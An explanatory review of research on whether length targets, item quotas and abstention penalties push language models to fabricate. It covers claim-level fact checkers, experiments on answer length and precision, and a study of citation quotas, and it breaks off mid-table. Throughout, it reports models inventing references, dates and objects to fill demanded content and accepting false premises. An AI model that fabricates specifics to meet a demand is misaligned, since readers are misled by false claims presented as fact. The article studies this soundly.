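# Does demand for more content push language models to fabricate?

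## What counts as fabrication, what counts as demand, and how the effect is measured

A large language model, a computer program that produces text in reply to requests, sometimes invents a book, a date or a court case and presents it in the form a real one would take. Researchers usually call this hallucination, and some call it confabulation. One suspected cause is the request itself. Suppose a student asks a model for ten references on lighthouse-keeping on one small Baltic island, a subject on which scholars have published four works. The model could list the four and stop, reply that it knows of none, or return ten entries with authors, years and journals, six of them invented. In the last case, the request for ten may have caused the six inventions, or the model may know so little about the island that it would have invented references anyway.

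Part of the answer lies in how language models are trained. Developers first train a network to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The result, a base model, continues whatever text it receives, and after the words "Further reading" a likely continuation is a list of references. The network learns the format of a reference well because it is regular and appears throughout the training text. But whether a particular article about a particular island exists is a single fact, which may have appeared in that text once or never. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared models at the usual stages: training on worked examples, then on preferences between answers, then, for some models, reinforcement learning, in which outputs that score well earn a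 reward. Each stage reflects someone's idea of a good answer, and a model may learn there whether to stop at four references or go on to ten.

Fabrication means a specific, plausible statement that is false or has no basis in what the model or person knows. It implies no intent to deceive. For borderline citations, Naboulsi's rule is to count a real article cited with the wrong year as real, and a real title attached to a different work's authors as fabricated, since no such work exists. Lucky guesses also count as fabrication under this definition because they have no basis, but checking them against the facts won't reveal them.

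Instead of fabricating, a model can often abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. If it does answer, the answer can be measured for factual precision and coverage. Factual precision is the share of its checkable claims that evidence supports, and coverage is how much of the relevant true information it contains. One safe sentence about the island can have perfect precision and almost no coverage. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) measured both and called coverage "recall". To measure recall, it extracted a list of facts from documents retrieved for each question and counted how many the answer included.

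### Kinds of demand

A demand is any feature of a request, a grading rule or a training reward that calls for more content than the answerer can reliably supply. Whether something counts as a demand therefore depends on the subject. A model can easily supply ten references on the French Revolution, but ten references on the island do not exist.

A length target, such as "write about 500 words", is the loosest kind of demand. A model can meet it without saying anything false, by adding background, repetition or vague remarks.

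An item quota leaves less room for vagueness, since a request for ten references calls for ten separate, specific items, and a date-of-birth box on a form calls for a date. Answer-forcing is a similar kind of demand in which the request leaves no permitted way to decline, as when a multiple-choice question has no "none of these" option. Psychologists have put human witnesses in the same position, in a procedure called forced confabulation.

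Penalties on abstention come from how a model is tested and trained, rather than from the request. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Training may have penalised "I don't know" many times before a user asks about the island, even if that user demands nothing.

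### More claims, or worse claims

Any of these demands could raise the number of false statements in two ways that are easy to confuse. The model may make more claims at the same error rate (the volume effect), or its error rate may rise (the rate effect). The numbers below are invented to show the difference.

| Answer | Claims | Precision | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 95% | 19 | 1 |
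| Long, same error rate | 100 | 95% | 95 | 5 |
| Long, higher error rate | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |

The short answer contains one false claim, and the long answer at 90% contains ten. Four of the nine extra false claims come from the greater number of claims and five from the higher error rate. If the long answer begins with the same 20 claims as the short one, then 9 of its 80 additional claims are false, so the error rate is about 11% in the added material, compared with 5% in the first 20 claims. The long answer still contains 90 true claims to the short answer's 19, and a reader who wants a full account and intends to check it could reasonably prefer it.

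The two effects call for different responses. If demand raises only the number of claims and not the error rate, a shorter answer loses true and false claims in the usual proportion, and the length itself is not a problem. When the error rate rises too, the demand has led the model to make claims it is more likely to get wrong, so at some point it would do better to stop.

A careless choice of measure can make an increase in the number of claims look like an increase in the error rate. One such measure is whether an answer contains anything false. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, 64% of 20-claim answers contain at least one false claim, and so do more than 99% of 100-claim answers, even though the error rate per claim is the same.

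### Building a fair test

A fair test keeps the model and the question fixed and varies only the demand. Comparing a talkative model with a terse one shows little about the effect of demand, because the two also differ in what they know. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied length this way. They gave GPT-4o the same requests for biographies and descriptions, adding only an instruction to write around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Precision fell by a few points at most over that range.

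A test of an item quota also needs to control for length, because asking for references tends to produce a longer answer. Naboulsi put each question to each model in four versions: a plain version, one that asked for at least two citations, one that said admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and one that asked for a thorough answer of comparable length without mentioning citations or sources. If the demand for length were the cause, the citation and length versions should have done about equally badly, but the citation version did clearly worse.

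Answers matched for length can still differ in how many items they contain, though. Answers to the request for citations contained 1.48 citations on average, compared with 0.97 in the length-matched answers. Naboulsi marks a whole answer as fabricated if any citation in it is, so answers with more citations are more likely to be marked even if each citation is equally reliable. For example, if each citation had a hypothetical 30% chance of being fabricated, 30% of answers with one citation would be marked, and 51% of answers with two. Adjusting for citation count shrank the measured effect considerably but did not remove it, so some of the apparent increase in the fabrication rate in such data comes from answers containing more citations.

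Some of the questions should also be unanswerable, either because the fact does not exist or because the needed information is missing. Any specific answer to these questions is invented, so no judge has to decide whether an obscure claim might be true. The difficulty is instead in showing that the thing does not exist. Naboulsi wrote 300 questions about non-existent works and cases. Each candidate was compared with four databases of articles and court decisions and rejected if its title nearly matched an entry. Naboulsi then removed any that were too close in meaning to a real work. In a trial, this meaning check rejected all 30 known near-duplicates.

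A test needs answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones, since a program that always replied "I don't know" would get every unanswerable question right. Answerable questions show how many useful answers a model loses by being cautious, but the score then depends on how non-answers are counted. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested a model that had been trained in a way that led it to write almost nothing in reply to open-ended requests. On one set of prompts, its precision was 0.101 when answers with no claims were scored as zero and 0.781 when they were left out.

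### Checking an answer claim by claim

Long answers are hard to mark because a single sentence can contain both true and false claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found both supported and unsupported information in 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT. They therefore split the text into atomic claims (their term is "atomic facts"), short statements that each contain one piece of information. If S of an answer's T claims are supported, its precision is S/T.

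Min and colleagues asked the model for a biography of each of 183 people and set aside the replies in which it abstained. Annotators then split each biography into atomic claims, starting from a machine-made draft, and other annotators checked every relevant claim against the English Wikipedia. The FActScore is the average precision of the remaining biographies. Because human checking cost about $4 a biography, the researchers also built an automatic version, in which a program retrieves Wikipedia passages and a second language model checks each claim against them.

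Zhao and colleagues illustrate two weaknesses of the automatic version with a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The checker rejects the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not mention it. The splitting step can also produce "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which does not identify the film.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, deals with both. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it stands alone, discards those irrelevant to the question, and by default runs five Google searches on each remaining claim before judging it. This takes nearly half an hour per answer when the steps run one after another. Zhao and colleagues designed a faster compromise called BAFE, which first compares every claim with a Wikipedia page. Only claims that fail there go on to the rewriting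 step and a single Google search, and a claim that fails both checks counts as an error.

To compare the three, Zhao and colleagues had three annotators with full internet access label 786 claims from 18 biographies, and treated the majority vote as the truth.

| Checker | Agreement with human majority | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
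| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

This comparison comes from the BAFE paper, so it isn't independent, and it covers only biographies. Even so, the gap between FActScore and the two methods that search the web is large, and the wider evidence offers an obvious explanation for it.

Agreement of 89.3% means that the verdict is disputed on about one claim in nine, while the differences in precision that Zhao and colleagues measured with BAFE are a few percentage points. Random mistakes would do little harm because they would affect short and long answers alike, but mistakes that become more frequent as demand increases are more worrying. Long answers get down to minor details, for which a search is most likely to find nothing even when the claim is true. Precision could then appear to fall only because evidence was harder to find, and a single average agreement figure cannot rule that out.

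Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore, a later checker of the same family that extracts only verifiable claims. Two of them labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. When the team used the subject's Wikipedia article as evidence instead of web search, the measured precision of long biographies dropped by about twenty points. Jafari and colleagues counted "contradicted" claims separately from "not supported" ones, and "not supported" was the largest group of all in every model and dataset. Much of the loss in precision therefore comes from claims for which the checker lacked evidence, and an unknown share of those claims is true.

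Checkers can also score answers too high. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score. Researchers disagree about whether to filter out irrelevant claims. Zhao and colleagues dropped SAFE's relevance step because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in their answers. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of long biographies, and filtering them out lowered precision by 4 to 7 points. They regard that drop as an upper limit, because the filter was right about only 55% of the claims it removed. Padding matters here because a model that meets a length target with trivial truths will look more precise than one that makes more informative claims.

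Splitting an answer into claims also adds noise. Two runs of VeriScore's extraction on the same answers returned identical lists of claims less than half the time, and *DnDScore* (2024) found that judging a claim together with its context changes which claims pass. No checker of this type catches an answer that gives a wrong overall impression through claims that are all true. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, acknowledges that logical proof has the same limit.

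Precision alone rewards saying little, so SAFE comes with a second score, F1@K, which is the harmonic mean of precision and a rough measure of coverage. Coverage is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. *HalluLens* (2025) describes K as a length that people prefer, and cites results for K = 64. With that K, the hypothetical short answer above, with one false claim, scores 0.45, while the long answer, with ten false claims, scores 0.95. The grading therefore includes a demand for content, though that may well be what a reader wants from an encyclopedia entry.

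### Why length can predict error without causing it

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared methods for detecting wrong answers to short factual questions, using two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It scored each method by the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the prompt included a few sample questions and answers, semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of ten sampled answers, scored 0.77 for Llama and 0.73 for Mistral. The average length of the sampled answers scored 0.72 and 0.71. Longer answers were more often wrong, and length alone predicted errors nearly as well as semantic entropy did.

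However, the prompt told the models to answer "as briefly as possible", so the long answers were failures to follow that instruction, and a model may fail to be brief because it lacks the knowledge to answer. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) reports that models are more uncertain when they give longer responses. An uncertain model spreads its probability over many possible first words, and often starts with a safe one that begins to repeat the question, which commits it to a longer sentence. Uncertainty would then cause both the length and the error, and shortening the answer would not reduce the uncertainty.

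The scoring in *The Illusion of Progress* adds to the correlation because it counts refusals as hallucinations, though refusing is the opposite of fabricating. A refusal ("I don't have enough information to answer this question") is much longer than an answer like "Paris". With sample questions in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 questions in one dataset, which by the study's accuracy figures is about 27% of everything it counted as wrong there. Refusals cannot explain all of the correlation, since Mistral refused only 11 of 3,842 trivia questions and the length of a single answer still scored 0.73 on that set.

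The study also lengthened answers by duplicating their sentences. On one dataset, this raised the detection score from 0.85 to 0.96, although no fact in any answer had changed. The study acknowledges in its limitations section that long answers can be accurate. An instruction to write 500 words avoids the main difficulty. The experimenter gives the same instruction whether or not the model knows the subject, so the requested length doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty.

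## Setting a length: what longer and shorter answers do to accuracy

Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct test of a length target. They asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for answers of about 100 to 500 words. The answers were biographies of the 183 people in Min and colleagues' test, some famous and some obscure, and accounts of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They measured the factual precision of each answer with BAFE, their claim checker.

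The precision of biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

### What the added words are worth

These averages overstate the accuracy of the added words because they include the more reliable opening of each answer. We can estimate the accuracy of the added words alone if we assume that answers make the same number of claims per word at every length. If 100 words contain 100 claims, a figure chosen for convenience, a 100-word biography has 94.5 true claims and a 200-word biography has 184.4, so the second hundred words add 89.9 true claims. A 500-word biography has 452.5, so the last three hundred words add 268.1, or about 89.4 per hundred.

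| Length of biography | Precision of the whole | Precision of the words added since the previous row | False claims, compared with 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 94.5% | – | 1 |
| 200 words | 92.2% | 89.9% | 2.8 times |
| 500 words | 90.5% | 89.4% | 8.6 times |

Answers five times as long therefore contain about 8.6 times as many false claims. At a constant error rate they would contain five times as many, so slightly more than half of the increase comes from the added length and the rest from a higher error rate. For the other subjects, the same calculation gives 8.2 times as many false claims. Those answers were much more reliable at 100 words, but in both groups the error rate in the added 400 words was a little less than double the rate in the first 100.

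The multiple of 8.6 for biographies assumes that 500 words hold five times as many claims as 100 words. If GPT-4o padded its long answers, so that they held only four times as many, the multiple would be 6.9. The model also wrote each answer separately, so the 500-word biography doesn't begin with the 100-word one.

Nearly all of the drop comes between the first hundred words and the second, and the next three hundred are hardly worse. Accuracy seems to fall slightly after the opening and then almost level off, rather than decline steadily. Zhao and colleagues' figures for single sentences show the same pattern. The first sentence of a biography was 97.1% precise, the second 92.0%, and all the sentences after the first 90.8% overall. An opening sentence usually contains a nationality, a profession and a date of birth, which almost every source on the person repeats.

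### Why precision falls

A language model writes each word on the basis of everything already in the answer, so one false statement could lead to others. To test this idea, called error propagation, Zhao and colleagues went through the claims of each biography in order and marked each one 0 if the checker supported it and 1 if it did not. They then computed the autocorrelation of the marks, which measures how well the mark on one claim predicts the mark on the claim k places later. For marks x₁ to x_N with mean x̄, it is

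r(k) = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

where the upper sum runs over the first N − k claims and the lower one over all N. A value of zero means that an error at one place says nothing about an error k places on. For neighbouring claims the value was about 0.1, and at greater distances they could not distinguish it from zero. Even the 0.1 may overstate propagation, since a single false sentence can yield two or three false claims in a row when the checker splits it up.

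They also falsified the first sentence of a biography and had the model continue from there. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. This cut the precision of first sentences from 97.1% to 83.0%. The precision of the second sentence barely changed, falling from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the precision of all the text after the first sentence rose very slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. However, a birth date that is wrong by a year and a day has few consequences for the rest of a biography. Giving Ford the wrong profession, or confusing him with a namesake, would be a harder test.

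*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) gives more weight to propagation. It asked models for the same facts in two ways, through simple questions with one-sentence answers and through a longer request that asked for several facts at once and told the model to supply only those. Almost all the models were more accurate on the simple questions. In the longer answers, accuracy fell for facts that came later in the request, and right and wrong answers tended to come in runs. Because the request determined which facts to supply, the model could not start with the ones it knew best, so a shortage of known facts cannot explain the decline unless the later facts were also harder. The runs are weaker evidence of propagation, because a model that knows a subject well will get several facts about it right in a row even if no answer influences the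 next.

A second possible cause is the amount of text the model must take into account as an answer grows. Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two sections and scored only the second, which always covered the person's career in 200 words. The first section, on early life or personal life, varied from 100 to 500 words. After 100 words on early life, the career section was 92.50% precise, and after about 400 words it was 92.26%. With personal life first, precision rose slightly, from 92.49% to 92.79%. The amount of preceding text therefore made little difference at these lengths, but we can't tell from this result what happens after several thousand words.

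They think the model runs out of reliable facts, which they call facts exhaustion. A short biography can be limited to the claims the model is most likely to get right, while a longer one has to include claims it is less likely to get right. To test this, they kept each answer at about 400 words and varied the number of topics. In one condition, the model wrote separate answers on a person's early life and career. In the other, it covered both topics in one answer, with 200 words on each, and then wrote a second answer with the topics in reverse order. When the claims from the two answers are pooled, each topic has about 400 words in both conditions.

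| Topics | One topic per answer | Two topics per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.0% | 88.3% |
| Early life and personal life | 82.5% | 85.4% |

Two topics also did better for the remaining pair, and the gains across all three pairs ranged from 2.25 to 2.86 points. Total length was the same, so it cannot explain the difference. With two topics, the model did not have to go as far into either one.

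Together with the first experiment, these figures suggest that narrowing the subject lowers precision more than lengthening the answer does. Lengthening an ordinary biography from 100 to 500 words lowered precision by four points. Answers of 400 words confined to early life or personal life were eight points less precise than 500-word biographies whose contents the model could choose.

The case for exhaustion is still indirect because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, they could not look inside GPT-4o to see what it knew. Missing evidence could also explain some of the gap between one topic and two, since a search may find nothing on the details of somebody's childhood.

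One of their own examples fits the explanation badly. The 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru gives 2009 as the year he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court, which they mark as false. The 100-word version dated the start of the same post to February 2010. So the longer answer gave a different date for a fact the shorter one had already covered, rather than adding a more obscure fact.

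### Newer models and answers from documents

These results all come from one 2024 model. A model that knows more should run out of reliable facts later, so a current model's percentages would probably differ, even if length affects accuracy in the same direction.

Two papers from October 2026 bear on the question, though neither repeats the experiment. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tested agents, models that search for material over many steps before they answer, on questions of law. Models that wrote longer answers were more often fully correct, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, which the paper attributes to differences in ability between the models. GPT-5.5 came second with about 990 words per answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 and the experts' reference answers averaged 536. Much of the extra length was safe padding: headings, background and step-by-step treatment of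 undisputed points.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared concise and verbose prompts for systems that answer from retrieved documents. Concise answers were more faithful to the documents on the raw scores, but verbose answers were more faithful after a statistical adjustment for length. The paper concludes that concise answers had looked better only because they contain fewer claims to check. That conclusion goes too far, because adjusting for length removes every effect of length, including any rise in the error rate. The adjustment can show that verbose prompts do no harm apart from making answers longer, but it can't show that the added length is harmless.

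The relationship between length and faithfulness varied by type of question. Longer answers were clearly less faithful (a correlation of −0.56) on SQuAD v2, where the right answer is usually a short phrase from a passage. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, the correlations were about −0.25 and not statistically significant. When three words fully answer a question, a model that keeps writing has little left to add from the document.

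### Errors that gather at the end

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they tested were less reliable at the end of a summary than at the beginning, even with the source document in front of them. This suggests that running out of knowledge is not the only problem. They asked four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini) to summarise Wikipedia articles of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Short summaries were between 100 and 200 words, and long ones were up to 30% of the length of the source. They split each summary into atomic claims, and a second model scored how strongly the best-matching part of the source supported each claim.

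They then divided every summary into five equal parts. In Llama's long summaries of the longest articles, support fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. The last fifth scored lowest, or tied for lowest, at every article length. The same thing happened with scientific papers and government reports. Short summaries by every model except Mistral also declined towards the end, though less steeply. Mistral's long summaries were about as well supported at the end as elsewhere, so writing at length does not always lead to more errors towards the end.

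Summaries might simply put the important, well-supported points first and the marginal ones last. To test that, Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news articles. Support in those summaries dipped in the middle and recovered by the end, while support in Llama's summaries of the same kind of article dropped below 0.6.

Their preferred explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of a text as it produces the next word. They report nearly four times as much attention on the final sentence of Llama's summaries as on the first or middle one, but about equal attention across all three in Mistral's. They think Llama relies increasingly on what it has already written and less on the source. This is plausible but unproven, because the evidence is a contrast between two models that differ in many other ways.

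Changing the procedure can reduce the problem, whatever its cause. Yang and colleagues tried four remedies on articles of 7,000 tokens, where the last fifth of Llama's summaries scored 0.64. The best was summarising the article in chunks and merging the results, which raised the last fifth to 0.75 and left the first fifth almost unchanged. A decoding method designed to keep the model closer to its source improved most of the earlier parts but not the last. The chunking result resembles Zhao and colleagues' finding about topics, where several short pieces of writing were more reliable than one long one. Chunking requires extra requests, and merging could introduce errors.

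Models that describe images also make errors late in their answers, and here the evidence points back towards exhaustion, meaning that the model runs out of accurate things to say. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, studied three such models (LLaVA 1.5, Qwen VL Chat and MiniGPT-4) on 500 photographs. Objects not in the picture tended to appear late in the description. The researchers then reduced how much was left to describe, either by cropping each photograph to about a third of its area or by including two sentences of accurate description in the request and asking for other details. Both changes made the invented objects appear earlier, and the more description the researchers supplied, the earlier they appeared.

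Zheng and colleagues conclude that length itself is not the cause. In their account, the model tries to keep its description coherent and complete without repeating itself, so when it has used up the objects it recognises, it adds others that would fit the scene. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar process with remembered facts instead of the contents of a photograph. However, the experiment measured where in a description the inventions occurred, and they can occur earlier without being more numerous.

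They also used this effect to produce invented objects on purpose. A model ends its answer by producing a special marker. To demand length and nothing else, they replaced that marker so that the model continued past the point where it would have stopped, where the objects it named were more likely to be imaginary. They then used those objects to recognise and suppress similar ones in ordinary descriptions, which improved results on all the benchmarks they tried.

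A model can also add material when nobody has set a length. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) had models rewrite doctors' replies to patients in a more empathetic tone. When the original had fewer than 200 characters, the rewrite contained between 1.45 times (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 1.9 times (Qwen) as many facts. When the original had more than 600 characters, the number of facts stayed about the same. For every model except Gemini, precision was 12 to 23 points lower on the short replies than on the long ones. Mistral's was 0.65 on short replies and 0.88 on long ones. Gemini's precision stayed between 0.90 and 0.95, even though it also added facts to the short replies.

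### When a short answer does worse

Asking for shorter answers has its own risks. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a set of safety tests from the company Giskard, gave 17 models questions in English, French and Spanish that treated satirical news articles as serious. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party wins the elections. No country does, and a model fails if it presents the satire as fact. One failing answer named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the French and Italian leaders.

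Each model answered 430 of these prompts with neutral instructions or none, and 446 with an instruction to answer concisely, briefly or "in a few words". Three of the 17 models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged all the answers, including their own, by majority vote. The brevity instructions made a statistically significant difference in 11 of the 17 models, and lowered resistance to the satire by up to 20%. The other six included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o, whose biographies became more precise at 100 words, was among the 11 and became less resistant to the satire when told to be brief.

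Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's own report on the result, attributes it to lack of space. To rebut a false premise, a model has to say that the premise is false and explain why, which usually takes more words than answering. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the judges' instructions accepted a reply that the model was not aware of any such event, and a model can say that in half a dozen words. An instruction to answer "in a few words" may also do harm by implying that an answer of a few words exists, such as the name of a country, which would make the instruction a mild form of answer-forcing. A version of the test that asked for a few words and also named "no such plan exists" as a possible reply would help to separate the two explanations.

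Dora's report refers to factual reliability in general, but the evidence is narrower. Phare contains both satirical and ordinary factual questions, but the significance tests for brevity cover only the satirical ones. The tests therefore give no reason to think a brief answer about a real person or event is less accurate than a long one.

The underlying weakness persists in newer models. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) covers a later round of tests that included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. None of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor of 18 months earlier. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were better than other models at debunking a false claim that the user stated outright, but no better when the falsehood was a premise of the question. The report gives no new comparison of brief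 and neutral instructions, so the size of the brevity effect in these models remains unknown.

Brevity seems to help on some reasoning problems. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) collected the results of 31 models on 1,485 quiz, reading and mathematics problems and picked out the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Hakim gave these problems to four large models and three small ones with word limits, such as 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, and the small models' fell by about three percentage points. Hakim attributes the large models' original mistakes to writing too much.

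The choice of problems inflates that result. Some of the 115 were included because large models failed on them under one particular prompt, and almost any change of prompt would turn some of those failures into correct answers. For the same reason, small models should do slightly worse under a new prompt on problems selected for their successes, and they did. Hakim also says that the large models were chosen partly for a strong tendency to overthink, which makes the estimate an upper bound. Testing a second prompt change unrelated to length would have shown how much of the 26 points came from brevity.

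The benefit also depended on the task. On mathematics and science problems, the large models overtook the small ones under the word limit. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the gap between them did not shrink, and Hakim suggests that those questions require the model to combine several sentences. The errors in all these tasks are mostly wrong answers and faulty reasoning, and few are the invented specifics that count as fabrication.

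### A case where asking for length seemed to help

One set of figures appears to contradict the idea that length targets cause errors. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) needed long answers to test a method of detecting hallucinations, so they used LongFact, a collection of requests for detailed accounts of general subjects. With the original requests, 83.6% of Mistral Nemo's answers and 72.8% of Llama 3.3 70B's counted as hallucinated. When they added a request for about 180 words, the rates fell to 12.3% and 14.8%. The rate for a base model, which does not follow instructions, hardly changed, going from 92.9% to 90.4%.

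The added instruction set a length and also asked for three distinct, numbered aspects of the subject, each explained in four to five sentences. Zhao and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to expect some benefit from spreading the words over several topics, so the structure could have helped even if the length did not.

The labels are a bigger problem, because GPT-5 mini judged each answer as a whole, without reference answers or a web search. Fujikawa and Sato found that its labels agreed with human labels 95.3% of the time, but they tested this on a different set of short answers and say the figure does not apply to the long ones.

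Fujikawa and Sato's counts for still longer answers suggest that their judge, GPT-5 mini, missed errors. In the training data, when the request was for 750 words on ten aspects, only 35 of Llama's 981 answers (3.6%) were counted as hallucinated. If each answer makes about 100 claims and a single false one should count, that rate implies roughly one false claim in 2,700. On similar subjects and at 500 words, Zhao and colleagues found about one unsupported claim in 32 from GPT-4o. Even a generous allowance for true claims that their checker rejected leaves an implausibly large gap. GPT-5 mini probably passed long, well-organised answers that were broadly right. Fujikawa and Sato warn against comparing these figures with those from the unmodified requests, and the figures are very weak evidence about the effect of length.

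### Choosing a length

The useful figure for choosing a length is the number of true claims the extra words add for each false one. In Zhao and colleagues' biographies, the first 100 words contain about 17 true claims per false one, and the next 400 contain about 8.5. For the other subjects, the figures are about 52 and 28. So 100 words is the better request when one false statement about a person would do more harm than eight or nine true ones would do good, as in an obituary. A reader who wants leads to follow up, and will check them, can reasonably ask for 500 words.

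Those are averages, and the subject matters more than the word count. *IUQ* (2026), a study of how to estimate a model's uncertainty in long answers, also found that models were often less faithful in biographies than on LongFact's general subjects. Users can't see what a model knows, but they can make a fair guess from how much people have published about the subject. Five hundred words on the French Revolution use a tiny part of what is in print, but the reliable sources on a provincial judge may not contain enough to fill that length, so it makes more sense to request a short paragraph about the judge.

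When an answer has to be long, covering several topics is safer than covering one in depth. Asking for 200 words each on a person's early life and career gave better results than asking for 400 words on either. If the reader needs depth on one narrow topic, it is better to supply documents, have the model summarise them in parts, and check the end of a long summary more carefully than its beginning.

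Asking the same question twice, at two different lengths, is an easy way to find claims that may be wrong. The two biographies of Kakru disagree about when the judge took up a post, which would alert even a reader who knew nothing about Indian courts. Agreement is less informative, because models can repeat their inventions. When Zheng and colleagues gave a model five different prompts about the same photograph, about 70% of the invented objects it named appeared in more than one answer.

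A strict word limit is a poor idea when the requester isn't sure that the event they're asking about happened. The correct answer to a question about the terms of an agreement between two governments may be that there was no agreement, and the requester loses little by leaving room for that answer. If the answer is too long, the requester can ask for a shorter version once the premise has held up.

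## Asking for a fixed number of items: references, lists and form fields

An item quota is harder to fill with background material than a length target. In November 2026, Naboulsi published the most careful test of such a quota. Naboulsi fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any answers.

The test used 900 questions that called for a source. A third were about well-known works, a third about real but obscure ones (most with 2 to 49 citations), and a third about works that do not exist. Each third was split equally among US federal case law, scientific papers and medical papers. Naboulsi tested Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion, each at four points in its training, from the base model to the finished assistant, for a total of twelve models.

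Every model answered every question in its plain form and in the three other versions described earlier, for a total of 43,200 answers. The quota version included a request for "at least two academic citations supporting your claim", with authors, year, title and venue.

### What a quota of two did

In the post-trained models, the quota raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7%, an increase of 39.5 percentage points. In the base models, the share fell by 8.3 points, from 9.0% to 0.8%. The study's main result is the 47.8-point difference between these two changes.

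The base models often ignore instructions, and when asked for citations they mostly stopped citing anything, so they were not being more careful. The 39.5-point rise is therefore the relevant figure for someone using a finished assistant. It barely changed when Naboulsi added three more models, although the gap between base and post-trained models narrowed to 41.5 points. One of the three, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated in 47.8% of answers to the plain request and 71.7% of answers to the request with a quota, so not every base model responds by citing less.

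When asked for a longer answer, the post-trained models fabricated citations in 45.5% of their answers, 28.4 points below the quota version. In Naboulsi's preregistered analysis, the difference was only 12.6 points. That analysis accepted any citation that a database search matched to a real work, but when Naboulsi checked 20 of these by hand, 8 were fabricated. The corrected analysis rechecked 6,852 of the accepted citations and rejected 27% of them. The quota version contained more of these wrongly accepted citations, so the correction widened the gap. The true size of the gap is uncertain, but both figures are well above the 5 points that Naboulsi had set in advance as the minimum for blaming the request for citations.

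The effect also depended on the kind of question. These are the shares of answers with a fabricated citation, for all twelve models together:

| Work asked about | Plain question | Two citations | Longer answer | Uncertainty permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| Real but obscure | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
| Non-existent | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

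The quota raised the fabrication rate most on well-known works, where the rate nearly tripled. A question about one famous court decision has one obvious source, so asking for two probably led the models to come up with another. The results on legal questions fit this explanation. The proper source for these questions is a court decision, but the prompt specified "academic" citations, and the fabrication rate rose from 17.9% to 53.7%.

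For non-existent works, the rate was already high, and asking for a longer answer raised it more than asking for citations did. But the table understates the quota's effect on finished assistants, because it includes the base models, which almost stopped citing under the quota.

Part of the increase comes from the larger number of citations per answer. Among answers that cited anything, the plain ones averaged 1.3 citations and about 50% contained a fabrication, while the quota ones averaged 2.2 and about 78% did. If each citation in the quota answers had been as reliable as those in the plain answers, and errors were independent, about 69% of the quota answers would have contained a fabrication. On this rough estimate, the extra citations explain about two thirds of the rise and less reliable citations explain the rest. Fabrications probably cluster in the same answers, in which case the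 extra citations explain less.

### What post-training changed

On the obscure questions, the estimated rate of fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the finished ones, mostly because the finished models cite more often. The last column below is the share of answers with a fabrication divided by the share with any citation, over all questions and prompts.

| Model family | Answers with any citation, base to finished | Answers with a fabricated citation | Fabrication among answers that cite |
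|---|---|---|---|
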